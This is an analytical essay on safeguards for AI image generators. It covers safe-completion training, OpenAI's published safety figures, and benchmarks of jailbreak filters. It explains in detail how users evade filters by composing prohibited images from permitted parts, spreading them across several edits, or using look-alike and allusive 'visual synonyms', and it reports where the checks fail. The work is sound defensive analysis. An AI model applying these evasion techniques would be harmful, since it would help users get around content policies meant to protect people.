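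Verification checks who the user is rather than the reason they give for the request. OpenAI's partner exceptions work this way, and any written terms attached to them give OpenAI something to enforce if a partner breaks them. But knowing that a request comes from a museum doesn't prove that the picture is for the catalogue. Individual review is also slow and suits organisations better than freelancers, students or the skating club's volunteer.

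Providers more often use what they know about a user to tighten the rules than to loosen them. With GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) sought to stop users it believed might be under 18 from creating some categories of age-inappropriate images. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Misjudging a user's age either stops an adult from making some images or puts a teenager under the adult rules, whereas wrongly approving a partner can let someone make images that are off limits to everyone else.

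A generator that offers a safe version doesn't have to choose between trusting the user and refusing. The penguin may suit the author nearly as well as a snowman, and the leaflet loses little, but the museum can't use the pleasant garden picture it gets.

### How safe completion works

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe completion, a training method for this last approach. They designed it for text models and used it in GPT-5. The method trains a model to be as helpful as it can without breaking the policy, rather than to classify the user's intent and then comply or refuse.

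Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt and the relevant written policy, reasons about both, and answers. It can answer fully, give general guidance without the risky details, or refuse and suggest an alternative. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so that it applies the policy without seeing it.

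In the second stage, the model tries out responses and receives a reward for each:

r = h · s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. A response with a serious violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes offering a good alternative or clearly explaining a refusal, so the model can still get a reward when it can't do what the user asked.

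Suppose, with invented scores, that a snowman in the children's story example has h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A vaguely snowman-like figure with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 would earn 0.45, and the penguin, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, would earn 0.7. The model therefore learns to prefer the penguin without anyone having to establish whether the story exists.

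Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two text models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts with unclear intent, but slightly more to openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

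These results don't necessarily apply to pictures. A text model can describe a chemical process in general terms and leave out the quantities, but a picture usually either contains a snowman or doesn't, so a safe version often has to replace or remove what the user wanted.

### The figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0

In April 2026, OpenAI published figures for Images 2.0, an image generator that uses safe completion. Before any blocking, 685 of the 3,112 pictures (22.0%) made from adversarial prompts in instant mode violated policy. In thinking mode, where OpenAI used safe-completion training, 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) did. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough to measure recall.

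OpenAI attributes the difference to safe completion. That is plausible, but thinking mode also adds reasoning, web search and other tools, and the test doesn't separate their effects. The figures also don't measure whether the safe pictures were useful. A picture of a snowy garden counts as a success even if the request came from a real museum that needed a snowman. The test covered OpenAI's policy areas broadly, so it doesn't isolate requests that relied on a harmless-looking context.

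With the prompt and image checks in place, almost the same share of attempts ended safely in both modes, 99.1% in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The checks caught 96.1% of violative pictures in instant mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. If they had caught 96.1% in both, they would have missed a violative picture in about 0.3% of thinking-mode attempts instead of 0.8%. Perhaps safe completion removes the obvious violations and leaves the ones that are harder for any check to recognise.

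How often a prompt can be answered with a safe picture also varies with the subject. In OpenAI's September 2026 tests of the main Images 2.5 model, 90.4% of adversarial prompts about politics led to a safe picture, though OpenAI doesn't say how often the model had deliberately changed the request. For sexual content the figure was 10.4%, and the service blocked 89.1% of the prompts.

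## Composition: permitted parts that make a prohibited whole

In the simplest form of composition, a user gets a prohibited image by describing its permitted parts. Under a rule against snowmen, she can ask for three white balls stacked on a lawn, with a carrot in the middle of the top one and a hat above it. She doesn't have to name a snowman or give a reason for wanting one. The rule allows balls, carrots and hats, but the picture shows a snowman.

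In that example, all the parts are in one prompt. A second form combines a picture with words. A picture of a puddle with a hat and a carrot in it is permitted, and so are the words "He was taller yesterday", but writing those words across the picture makes it show a melted snowman. In a third form, the user spreads the parts over several edits, asking for one ball, then another on top of it, and so on, so that no single request describes a snowman.

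### Why checking the parts fails

The simplest check tests each part of a request separately and refuses the request if any part is prohibited. It allows the ball, the carrot and the hat, so it also allows the prohibited snowman they make. The provider could tighten this check only by prohibiting one of the parts, which would also block harmless requests, such as a greengrocer's request for a picture of carrots.

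Listing the forbidden combinations doesn't work either. A thousand permitted objects form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, far too many to review. The list would also block innocent pictures that contain the same objects, such as a child in a hat feeding a carrot to a rabbit beside a few snowballs. The objects make a snowman only when they are arranged as one, and a list of objects doesn't include their arrangement.

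### Why adding up scores fails too

A more flexible check gives each part a risk score and refuses when the total passes a threshold, so two slightly doubtful parts can together trigger a refusal. But for some combinations, no set of scores gives the right verdicts. An example with two captions and two pictures is enough to prove this.

| | Empty desert | Large crowd |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | Insult | Kind |
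| "Look how few people dislike you" | Kind | Insult |

Over the desert, the first caption means that nobody loves you. Over the crowd, the second means that all these people dislike you. Suppose the policy bans insults and the check refuses when the total exceeds a threshold T. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scores of the two captions, b₁ the score of the desert and b₂ the score of the crowd. To get all four verdicts right, the check needs

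a₁ + b₁ > T

a₁ + b₂ ≤ T

a₂ + b₁ ≤ T

a₂ + b₂ > T

Adding the first and last lines gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2T, but adding the middle two gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2T. These contradict each other, so no such scores exist. An additive check can get at best three of the four right.

Averaging, weighting or multiplying the scores doesn't help, and neither does taking the higher one. The desert would have to score as riskier than the crowd for the first caption, and as less risky for the second. Any rule therefore fails if it gives each picture a single risk score and never becomes more lenient as that score rises.

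A check can succeed if it compares the caption's claim with the picture's content. Let x be +1 for the first caption and −1 for the second, and let y be +1 for the desert and −1 for the crowd. The product xy is +1 for both insults and −1 for both kind messages, so a check that refuses when xy is positive gets all four cases right. Both variables describe content rather than risk, and the check has to keep these descriptions until it can combine them. It may not need the picture itself, because an accurate written description of the desert would be enough.

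### Hateful Memes

Researchers met this problem in social media moderation before image generators were widely used. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark, built at Facebook AI, that tests whether software can judge a picture and its caption together. The first caption in the table comes from one of the paper's illustrations, where it appears over a tumbleweed.

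The Hateful Memes Challenge started from more than a million images posted in public groups and discarded memes containing slurs, since a text filter could catch those without the picture. Annotators rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs and rated them for hatefulness. For hateful memes, they then looked for "benign confounders", minimal replacements of the picture or caption that make the meme harmless. A classifier that reads only the caption gives the same label to a hateful meme and to its harmless version with a different picture, so it must get one of them wrong.

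The finished collection has 10,000 memes. Half of the test set is hateful, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture alone | 52.7% |
| Caption alone | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Picture and caption features joined in a small classifier | 61.5% |
| Best joint model | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

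The third row shows an additive check in practice. Adding the picture's score to the caption's improved accuracy by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The proof above doesn't fully explain this weak result, because a hateful meme and its two confounders fill only three of the four boxes in such a table, and an additive check with the right scores can classify all three correctly. The scores used here evidently weren't the right ones, as they came from classifiers that had each judged only the picture or only the caption.

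The classifier in the next row received both parts together and did no better than using the caption alone. The proof therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that seeing the combination is enough. A check needs the combination, but it also has to learn how the parts relate.

*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-place entry among 3,173 participants in the accompanying competition, cites a lower machine score, 64.73%, as the state of the art. Even the human score leaves much room for disagreement. Kiela and colleagues found only moderate agreement between annotators, despite four hours of training and a written definition, so some of the remaining error probably comes from the definition of hate speech.

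The benchmark also allows a shortcut. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the hateful memes became harmless when their captions were replaced with descriptions of the picture. A model could therefore learn that descriptive captions are safe, which would require comparing the caption with the picture but not understanding the insult.

The models of 2020 are out of date, but the benchmark's design is still in use. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) tests a newer model on the benchmark and describes a consensus that effective moderation has to handle text and images together. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies a similar idea to pictures without captions. Its benchmark pairs unsafe images with minimally edited safe versions, in which a weapon might become a camera, and then varies the written policy. A check that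 has only learned what dangerous pictures usually look like will struggle with both the edits and the policy changes.

### A benchmark for image generators

Hateful Memes tests software that judges existing memes. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tests generators that can produce such combinations, and the filters meant to block them. Linguists use "pragmatic" to describe meaning that depends on context.

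The benchmark has 1,400 prompts, each asking for a picture containing text. The picture and the text are acceptable separately but break OpenAI's usage policy together. Hate speech accounts for 500 prompts, physical harm for 400, fraud for 300 and pornography for 200. All nine generators in the study produced prohibited images, at average rates from 7.4% to 69.1%.

DALL·E 3 was near the top at 68.2%. That figure includes only the pictures that got through OpenAI's filters, which stopped 23.1% of the requests. Counting every request lowers the rate to about 52%.

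Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion modified to avoid unsafe content, had the lowest rate. Liu, Lai and colleagues attribute this mainly to bad spelling. The model drew a recognisable part of the requested words correctly in 3.3% of cases, compared with 50.4% for DALL·E 3, and the prohibited combination depends on legible text. This accidental protection has been disappearing as generators get better at writing, and OpenAI counts dense text among the strengths of Images 2.0. The 2024 rates are therefore a poor guide to current services, which also have different safeguards.

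The rates are also less exact than they look. GPT-4o classified the pictures, and its labels matched human labels on 74.3% of a sample of 482. It wrongly flagged 24.3% of the safe pictures in that sample. At that error rate, every generator would have scored at least 24.3%, yet Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4%. GPT-4o's error rate must have varied between generators, so small differences between their scores mean little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less accurate, matching the human labels only 53.9% of the time on a sample where guessing would score 50%.

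### How the filters did

To test prompt checks, Liu, Lai and colleagues made four safe variants of each unsafe prompt by removing or replacing one of its halves. These variants serve as benign confounders for requests. Of the resulting 7,000 prompts, 80% were safe, so a filter that allowed everything would be 80% accurate.

| Prompt check | Accuracy across the four policy areas |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | 80.0% |
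| Blocklists from two image services | 79.1–79.8% |
| Similarity to descriptions of banned content | 78.9–79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.8–77.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 76.8–80.3% |

The blocklists performed as expected for a method that matches individual terms. Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts, scored 76.5% as published. After retraining on examples of this kind, it scored 80.0%, the same as with no filter.

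These prompts contained both halves of the combination, so a language model had all the information it needs, according to the proof. Yet OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached only 71.0% when given worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. Liu, Lai and colleagues suggest that the language models may not fully infer what the picture will contain.

Accuracy is an awkward measure here, however. A filter that catches half the unsafe prompts and refuses one safe prompt in eight also scores 80%, although it would be far more useful against abuse than no filter. A filter that scores near or below 80% was no better overall than no filter on this mixture of prompts, but it may still have caught some of the unsafe ones.

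Three classifiers that examined finished pictures did little better. The strongest, Q16, was right 65.0% of the time on hate speech, while approving every picture would have been right 59.9% of the time. On pornography, it beat approving every picture by 0.3 points. The classifiers had learned to recognise disturbing or explicit scenes, and a picture whose harm depends on a line of text may contain neither.

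### Judging the finished picture

When a user describes a snowman part by part, the rule is easiest to enforce on the finished picture. The generator has already assembled the parts, so the image check only has to recognise a snowman, however the user divided up the description.

Pictures that contain writing are harder to check because the checker has to read the words, recognise the scene and relate the two. This requires a multimodal model (one that handles both text and images). OpenAI's safety reasoning model is multimodal, so it can attempt the comparison, although it misses some pictures that break the rules.

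An image generator's checks can't detect a caption that the user adds later in another program. If a user downloads a picture of an empty desert and captions it this way, the provider has drawn only a desert, and the website where the user posts the result is better placed to judge it.

Animation is another kind of composition, in which the parts are frames. A still of a raised hand could come from a wave or a slap. OpenAI added animated GIFs in Images 2.6. Citing the system card, the news site Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that a violation can arise from the motion or the order of frames even when each frame is acceptable. OpenAI made some rules stricter for GIFs than for still images, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

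The same difficulty arose with OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2. The company used automated systems to scan scene descriptions and audio transcripts as well as individual frames. A description such as "a man slaps his neighbour" records an action that may be unclear from a single frame.

### Judging an upload together with the instruction

When a user edits a photograph, the two parts, the upload and the instruction, arrive separately. A photograph of two stacked snowballs is harmless, and so is the instruction "put a third ball on top and give it a carrot nose", which might refer to a cotton wool sculpture. Separate checks would allow both.

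A joint check evaluates what the instruction would do to this particular photograph. A multimodal model can describe the photograph, work out what the edit would change, and compare the expected result with the policy. It can do this before the generator starts, so the service doesn't make a picture it will withhold.

It can also settle cases that a check on the finished picture can't. The snowman rule forbids the service to draw snowmen, but a user's family photograph may already contain one. The table assumes that the provider interprets the rule as banning only the addition of snowmen and allows any that were already there.

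| Uploaded photograph | Instruction | Upload alone | Finished picture alone | Upload and instruction together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stacked snowballs | Add a third ball with a carrot nose | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Family beside a snowman | Brighten the sky | Refuse (wrongly) | Refuse (wrongly) | Allow |
| Family beside a snowman | Replace the snowman with a tree | Refuse (wrongly) | Allow | Allow |

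The second row matters for photographs of real people. Someone may have good reason to retouch a picture of himself already wearing a ridiculous costume, but adding the costume to a picture of a colleague could be a way of humiliating her. The finished pictures may look equally innocent or cruel, so a reviewer needs the original to tell what the service added.

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, lists a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" among its safeguards, to identify malicious edits. The April card for Images 2.0 doesn't include this check, though the April system may already have caught some of these edits, since its monitor received text as well as images.

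OpenAI hasn't published a separate score for the combined analysis. In its overall adversarial test, the safeguards failed to stop a violating image for 1.09% of prompts with the main Images 2.5 model and 1.64% with Images 2.0. That difference isn't statistically significant, and OpenAI had also changed the generator, so the improvement can't be credited to any one check.

### Keeping a record across edits

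If a user builds a snowman over four edits, an image check should catch it at the fourth without any information about the first three. A record of the earlier edits is useful when the decision depends on how the user made the image.

The joint check in the table allows a snowman that was in the user's own photograph. If the service has drawn two stacked balls on an empty lawn at the user's request, a joint check that receives only the latest picture and instruction can't detect that the service added them. If a finished snowman gets past the image check once, the next edit would start from a picture that already contains one, and the joint check would treat it as part of the user's original photograph.

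Small changes can also accumulate. A provider might let users retouch a photograph as long as no edit changes it by more than some limit δ. Let x₀ be the original, xₜ the picture after t edits, and d a measure of how different two pictures are. For any ordinary measure of distance,

d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ≤ nδ

A limit on each edit guarantees only that the total change after ten edits is at most ten times the limit. A heap of snow could become a snowman through ten edits that each make it slightly rounder. To prevent this, the provider can store the original picture, compare every new picture with it, and require d(x₀, xₜ) ≤ δ each time. No other pictures need to be stored.

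The record has to preserve what the user asked for or what the pictures showed. A running total of risk scores might be simpler to keep, but it would miss the combination of a ball, another ball and a carrot, because each scores zero and so the total is zero.

*MTEdit* (2026), which measures the quality of repeated edits, gives an automated judge different amounts of the editing history for different scores. To score whether the generator followed the latest instruction, the judge receives the pictures before and after that edit. For a second score, it receives the original picture, the current one and every instruction so far. For a third, it receives the entire sequence of instructions and pictures. A safety check could use any of these three sets of inputs, of which the first would require the least computation and the last would provide the most information.

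Even in that field, research on long editing sessions is recent. *ACEdit* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks chained three to five edits, and extends one of them to ten. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) also uses ten-edit sessions, in which the generator works only from its previous output. All three papers measure whether pictures stay faithful and attractive, but none measures whether a record helps a provider catch violations. A good safety test would need innocent ten-edit sessions as well as adversarial ones.

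### Privacy, computing and false alarms

A record of edits can contain photographs of people who never agreed to use the service, along with everything the user tried and abandoned. The provider can limit the intrusion by deleting the record when the session ends, but a user can then evade checks that rely on the record by downloading the picture and uploading it again in a new session. To close that gap by linking sessions, the provider has to keep material for longer and tie it to an account.

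Images 2.6 can already retain reference images so that users needn't upload them every time, according to ETV Bharat. Users who like that feature haven't necessarily agreed to let the provider search those images for signs of misuse, and a provider that does both should tell them so plainly.

A watermark might partly serve the same purpose with less storage. OpenAI embeds an invisible one in its pictures to show where they came from, and the service could use it to recognise its own pictures when users upload them again. The watermark wouldn't show which parts the service had drawn, because a family photograph with a brightened sky would carry the same mark as a snowman generated from scratch.

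The more pictures a check has to examine, the more computation it needs. If a user edits an uploaded photograph ten times, checking only the newest picture after each edit means examining 10 pictures in total. Comparing each new picture with the original means examining 20, and examining the whole sequence afresh after each edit means examining 65. Storing intermediate results would reduce the computation but add to the record.

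At this scale, even one joint check per image takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's 4 billion images a week come to more than half a billion a day. If a joint check took half a second on one processor, 500 million checks a day would keep about 2,900 processors busy around the clock. Services usually save money by running a fast filter first and sending only suspicious requests to a slower model. Composition undermines this, because a filter that examines the parts separately flags nothing. The provider needs another trigger for the joint check, such as an upload or writing in the picture.

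Checking the whole composition can reduce false alarms, as with the family photograph, but some will remain. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a prohibited composition, and a check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of 500 million requests a day, it would stop 45,000 prohibited requests and about 500,000 permitted ones, so only about 8% of its refusals would be correct. A user making ten innocent edits would have roughly a 1% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors were independent.

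Those odds are tolerable when a refused user only has to spend a few seconds rewording the request, but much too poor for suspending accounts automatically. They are also a reason not to refuse an early edit because of where it might lead, since somebody who asks for two stacked snowballs may want a snow lantern. The provider can keep the record and wait to refuse until an edit would complete the snowman.

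## Substitutes: asking for something that looks like or stands for the prohibited thing

A user who can't get an image of a snowman may settle for a substitute. Reports on image safety often use one term for three different kinds of request. The user can describe the prohibited thing without naming it, by asking for a figure of stacked snowballs. She can ask for a different thing that looks the same, such as a snowman-shaped figure made of white sand. Or she can ask for a permitted thing that only alludes to the prohibited one, such as a puddle on a lawn with a carrot and a hat in it.

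The figure of stacked snowballs, which came up under composition, is an ordinary snowman, so an image check that recognises snowmen should catch it however the user described it. Better software can't settle whether to block the sand figure and the puddle, because the provider first has to decide whether it meant to ban them.

### Where "visual synonym" comes from

The term "visual synonyms" was in use before image generators were. Around 2010, programs that searched for photographs of the same landmark cut each photograph into small patches and sorted the patches into groups called visual words. In *Landmark Image Retrieval Using Visual Synonyms*, Gavves and Snoek (2010) looked for what they called visual synonyms, pairs of visual words that were far apart in the program's numerical description but contained patches that looked alike. Gavves, Snoek and Smeulders (2012) developed the idea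 further in *Visual synonyms for landmark image retrieval*.

OpenAI gave the term "visual synonym" its present meaning in 2022, in the system card for DALL·E 2, which the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 179* ("Incident 179") lists as *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*. An early user's web page, *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, reproduces the passage, which defines visual synonyms as prompts for things that look similar to whatever the filters block. OpenAI had removed explicit pictures from the training data, which seemed to have made the model worse at answering direct requests for them, but users could still get similar results by describing what they wanted to see. In May 2022, *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2* (2022), a blog post about making art with the system, recommended the card and mentioned its discussion of visual synonyms.

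OpenAI used the term again in the DALL·E 3 card of October 2023, but defined visual synonyms slightly differently, as benign words that can produce content OpenAI would like to moderate. The 2022 definition was about things that look alike rather than words. The published example, "red liquid" for blood, fits both definitions, because the phrase can describe blood without naming it and also covers other liquids of the same colour. The prompt doesn't specify which liquid to draw, and a viewer may be unable to tell from the finished picture which one the generator drew.

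*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, extends the term "visual synonym" further, to harmless phrases that have strong visual associations with a harmful concept. It reports that text-focused defences stop explicit terms but miss visual synonyms.

### Three tests a policy can apply

A policy can judge a picture by what it depicts, by what it looks like or by its effect on viewers. To apply the snowman rule by effect, the provider has to say what the rule is for. It might be meant, for example, to spare children who are upset because their snowman melted.

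| Test | Figure of stacked snowballs | Identical figure made of sand | Puddle with a carrot and a hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the image depicts | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| What the image looks like | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| What effect it has on viewers | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The effect test's verdicts depend on the rule's purpose. If the provider had adopted the rule to avoid confusion with another company's snowman mascot, the puddle would be harmless. The effect test can also be more lenient than the others, since it might allow a snowman so small and far away that no child would mind it.

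The depiction test is the most natural reading of the rule "no snowmen", and it gives users the most freedom. Its main weakness is that there is often no fact about what a generated picture depicts. A photograph depicts a sand figure because the figure was in front of the camera, but a generated picture has no such subject. If the figure is white and the background is plain, the only evidence of what it is made of is the user's prompt. The service could produce two identical files, one permitted and one prohibited, and nobody who found them later could tell which was which. The provider could require visible signs of sand, such as a beach and a bucket, but then it would be judging what the picture looks like instead of what it depicts.

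The appearance test avoids this problem, because a panel of viewers or a trained classifier can apply it to the picture alone. But resemblance isn't what makes most things harmful. Red liquid on a kitchen floor looks the same whether somebody was injured or dropped a bottle. A provider that judges by appearance has to refuse both pictures, even to users who wanted the harmless one. Resemblance also comes in degrees. If 60 out of 100 viewers take a stack of white cushions for a snowman, the provider needs a reason for setting the limit at 50 rather than 70.

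The effect test comes closest to the rule's purpose, and it is the only test that covers the puddle. But the provider must predict the effect before anyone has seen the picture, and viewers react differently. *or, of assumptions, biases and filters* quotes the DALL·E 2 card, which acknowledges that whether something is explicit depends on context and that groups disagree about what counts as hate speech. The effect test also has no natural limit. A bare lawn in spring might upset a child whose snowman stood there, but a user can't be expected to foresee that, so a ban on every upsetting picture doesn't tell users what they may draw.

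### Film blood, familiar faces and ambiguous symbols

A still from a film shows an actor covered in fake blood. Under the depiction test, whether the still is prohibited depends on whether the policy applies to what was photographed, an unhurt person in make-up, or to the story, in which the character is wounded. Under the appearance test, the still counts as a picture of a wound, so a policy that bans bloody wounds would also block a good deal of ordinary film publicity. The effect on viewers depends partly on whether they know the still is from a film. Some people may take it for a news photograph unless the title is printed across it, as on a poster.

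An unnamed look-alike of a real person is harder to judge. Suppose a user describes a face in detail and says the character is fictional, but everyone recognises the resulting picture as a well-known politician. A strict depiction test would allow the picture on the user's word, so it is nearly useless against deepfakes, which do their damage by looking like someone. The appearance test would block the picture, but it would also block a portrait of a private person who happens to resemble the politician. The effect test is based on whether the picture would deceive viewers or harm the politician, so it can allow an obvious caricature and block a realistic scene of something he never did.

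A generator can produce a public figure's face even when the user didn't intend it. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial of DALL·E 3 and found about 3,500 images containing public figures, some of whom the user hadn't asked for by name. A check on the finished image can catch people the user didn't name, which a filter that looks for names can't do.

When a symbol has several meanings, even a perfect description of the picture isn't enough to decide whether to allow it. Suppose a hate movement has adopted an old religious emblem. The emblem looks the same on a temple as on the movement's flag, so an appearance test applied only to the emblem must allow both or refuse both. The depiction test can use the surroundings, such as the temple, but it fails when the emblem appears on a blank background. The effect test gives different results for different groups, because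 the same picture may comfort a worshipper and frighten someone the movement has attacked. A provider has to decide whose reaction counts, and it can't settle that by measuring the picture.

### Why a longer blocklist can't solve the problem

The obvious response to a substitute is to add it to the blocklist. This fails for two reasons, and the first is the number of possible descriptions. Suppose a description of a snowman mentions five features, such as its shape, its colour and its hat, and English offers ten ways to express each. The features can come in any order, so the number of descriptions is

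10⁵ × 5! = 100,000 × 120 = 12,000,000

Mentioning a sixth feature raises the total to 720 million. People are also good at finding wordings that nobody listed. The first round of Quaye and colleagues' contest produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and images.

The provider could try to list the individual words instead of whole descriptions, but most of them have ordinary uses. Let q be the share of prompts containing a word that seek a prohibited picture, H the harm of letting one such prompt through, and C the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless one. Listing the word is worthwhile only if

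q · H > (1 − q) · C

Suppose a million prompts a week contain the word "sand", and 100 of them seek a snowman look-alike. Blocking "sand" stops those 100 and refuses 999,900 others, so it is justified only if each look-alike does about 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Once the word is blocked, most people seeking look-alikes will switch to another material, while people who want pictures of beaches will keep typing "sand". If only ten look-alike requests still contain the word, the required ratio rises to about 100,000. Each blocked word therefore becomes harder to justify after users learn about it.

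A complete list of visual synonyms is impossible even in principle, because OpenAI counts a phrase as one only if the user intends to get the prohibited content. A list contains only words, so it can't show whether a user who types "red liquid" is seeking prohibited content or just describing a red liquid.

Word filters already refused too much before anyone added ordinary vocabulary to them. In *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, an early user describes a week with DALL·E 2 in 2022. She couldn't get it to imitate the painter Pissarro, apparently because of the first four letters of his name. It also refused a request for Moby Dick, but she got a picture of the whale by leaving out the title and describing the animal. This is one person's experience, and she was guessing at the cause. Still, it shows that users with nothing to hide also learn to avoid forbidden words, so avoiding them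 is poor evidence of bad intent.

The best argument for longer lists is that software can now write them. *Moderator* (2024) lets a provider define banned content by object, style and action, so an entry might ban photographs of a snowman waving. A language model fills in any fields the provider leaves empty. Given other instructions, it also supplies ten synonyms for a term and splits broad categories into their members, such as "Disney characters" into Mickey Mouse and Donald Duck. With ten terms in each field, one entry would cover 1,000 combinations. The three fields also let the provider write narrower rules, such as one that bans the waving snowman in photographs but allows it in cartoons.

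Words for things that look alike needn't be synonyms. A language model asked for ten synonyms of "snowman" is unlikely to suggest a sand sculpture. The provider could ask it for look-alikes instead, but most of the words it listed would be ordinary ones like "sand".

The keyword filter's success in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* seems to suggest the opposite. According to the paper, the filter works because risky text usually contains specific risky words, whereas risk in a picture depends on a wider variety of cues. That is probably true of most careless or openly abusive requests, but it can't be true of substitution, where the user chooses words because they aren't risky.

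### Predicting the picture from the prompt

In 2022 OpenAI proposed a different remedy, which was to train prompt classifiers on the content that prompts lead to, as well as on explicit language. One way to do this is to generate n pictures from each training prompt p and label the prompt with the share that break the policy:

y(p) = (1/n) · Σᵢ v(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the pictures, and v(xᵢ) is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If seven out of ten pictures made from "a round white figure in a winter garden" show a snowman, the prompt's label is 0.7. The classifier learns to predict the label from the words, and the provider refuses prompts with a high predicted value. OpenAI later took the opposite shortcut for DALL·E 3, labelling pictures according to their prompts, which caused trouble.

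Such a classifier can learn that a harmless phrase tends to produce a prohibited picture, and can generalize to similar phrases. But the labels are specific to one generator, so the provider has to make new ones when it replaces the generator. The labels also depend on v, because somebody has to decide whether the sand figure counts as a violation before the classifier can learn to predict it.

### Why an image check catches look-alikes but struggles with allusion

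An image check doesn't need to know how the user phrased the request. In a common design, which OpenAI used for DALL·E 3, an encoder turns the picture into a vector z and a small model turns the vector into a risk score. In the simplest version the score is

s = σ(w · z + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because σ never rises more steeply than ¼, the scores of two pictures with vectors z and z′ can differ by no more than

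|s − s′| ≤ ¼ · ‖w‖ · ‖z − z′‖

Suppose the weight vector has length 4 and the vectors for the snow figure and the sand figure are 0.05 apart. Their scores can then differ by at most 0.05, so if the snowman scores 0.95, the sand figure scores at least 0.90. A check that refuses anything scoring above 0.8 will stop both. That is the right result for a provider that applies the appearance test, but under the depiction test the check wrongly refuses the sand figure.

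The check will still miss anything its classifier hasn't learned to detect, whether the image shows the prohibited thing itself or a look-alike. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, an image filter that detected pornography well did worse on other kinds of risk, and none of the filters tested was designed to find copyright problems.

The puddle gets past this kind of check for another reason. Its vector is probably close to those of other puddles and far from those of snowmen. Viewers connect it to a snowman because they know that snow melts and that a carrot often serves as a nose. The provider could add pictures of puddles with carrots to the training data, but the next user might ask for a scarf on wet grass. The puddle picture could also be harmless, showing only shopping that somebody dropped in the rain.

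A safety reasoning model has a better chance because it can infer what happened before the scene in the picture. It also needs a limit, since enough steps of inference could connect any garden in March to a snowman. One workable limit is to estimate what share of viewers would think of a snowman without prompting, and to refuse the request if that share is above a set threshold. Any dispute is then at least about a number, which the provider can test on people.

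Checking the prompt can help when the user reveals what the allusion is about, for example by asking for "the place where the snowman used to be", but a careful user would ask only for the puddle, the carrot and the hat. In OpenAI's April 2026 test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 pictures that violated policy, and the prompt check caught 60 of those 87. OpenAI doesn't say what those pictures showed, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them relied on allusion.

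### How providers' rules treat look-alikes and allusions

One rule in OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E 2 combined the tests of what a picture depicts and how it affects viewers. As the early user quotes it, the rule banned bodily fluids, obscene gestures and other profane subjects that "may shock or disgust". A picture of an unspecified red liquid might not count as depicting a bodily fluid but still be banned for its effect.

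Newer rules tend to specialise. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI initially restricted uploads of images that feature a photorealistic person when it released Sora 2 in September 2025. This rule is about appearance, so it applies whether or not anyone can name the person. Its wording also seems to cover a lifelike computer-generated face, but not a cartoon of a real person. The rule is easy to apply and very broad, which suits a cautious first release better than a permanent policy.

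An allusion that only the sender and recipient understand can violate the harassment ban in OpenAI's usage policies, just as an explicit picture can. This is hard to enforce because an image check examines the picture, not the person who receives it. Google's rule against "gratuitous" violence also leaves room to consider an image's effect, so the same fake blood could be judged differently in an educational film and in a pointless close-up.

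In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing and states that such images violate its policies. OpenAI tests for fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but it reports the results in a category that also includes religious satire, jailbreak attempts and other subjects, with no separate figure for look-alikes. The safeguards failed to stop a violating image for 1.64% of the prompts in that category, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

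OpenAI also reports that it has moved from matching pictures against a taxonomy of banned content towards evaluating the real risk of harmful output. That sounds like a move towards the effect test, although it concerns how OpenAI grades its safeguards rather than what it tells users. Neither of its 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 explains how the graders judge that risk, so users can't predict the verdict on an ambiguous picture.

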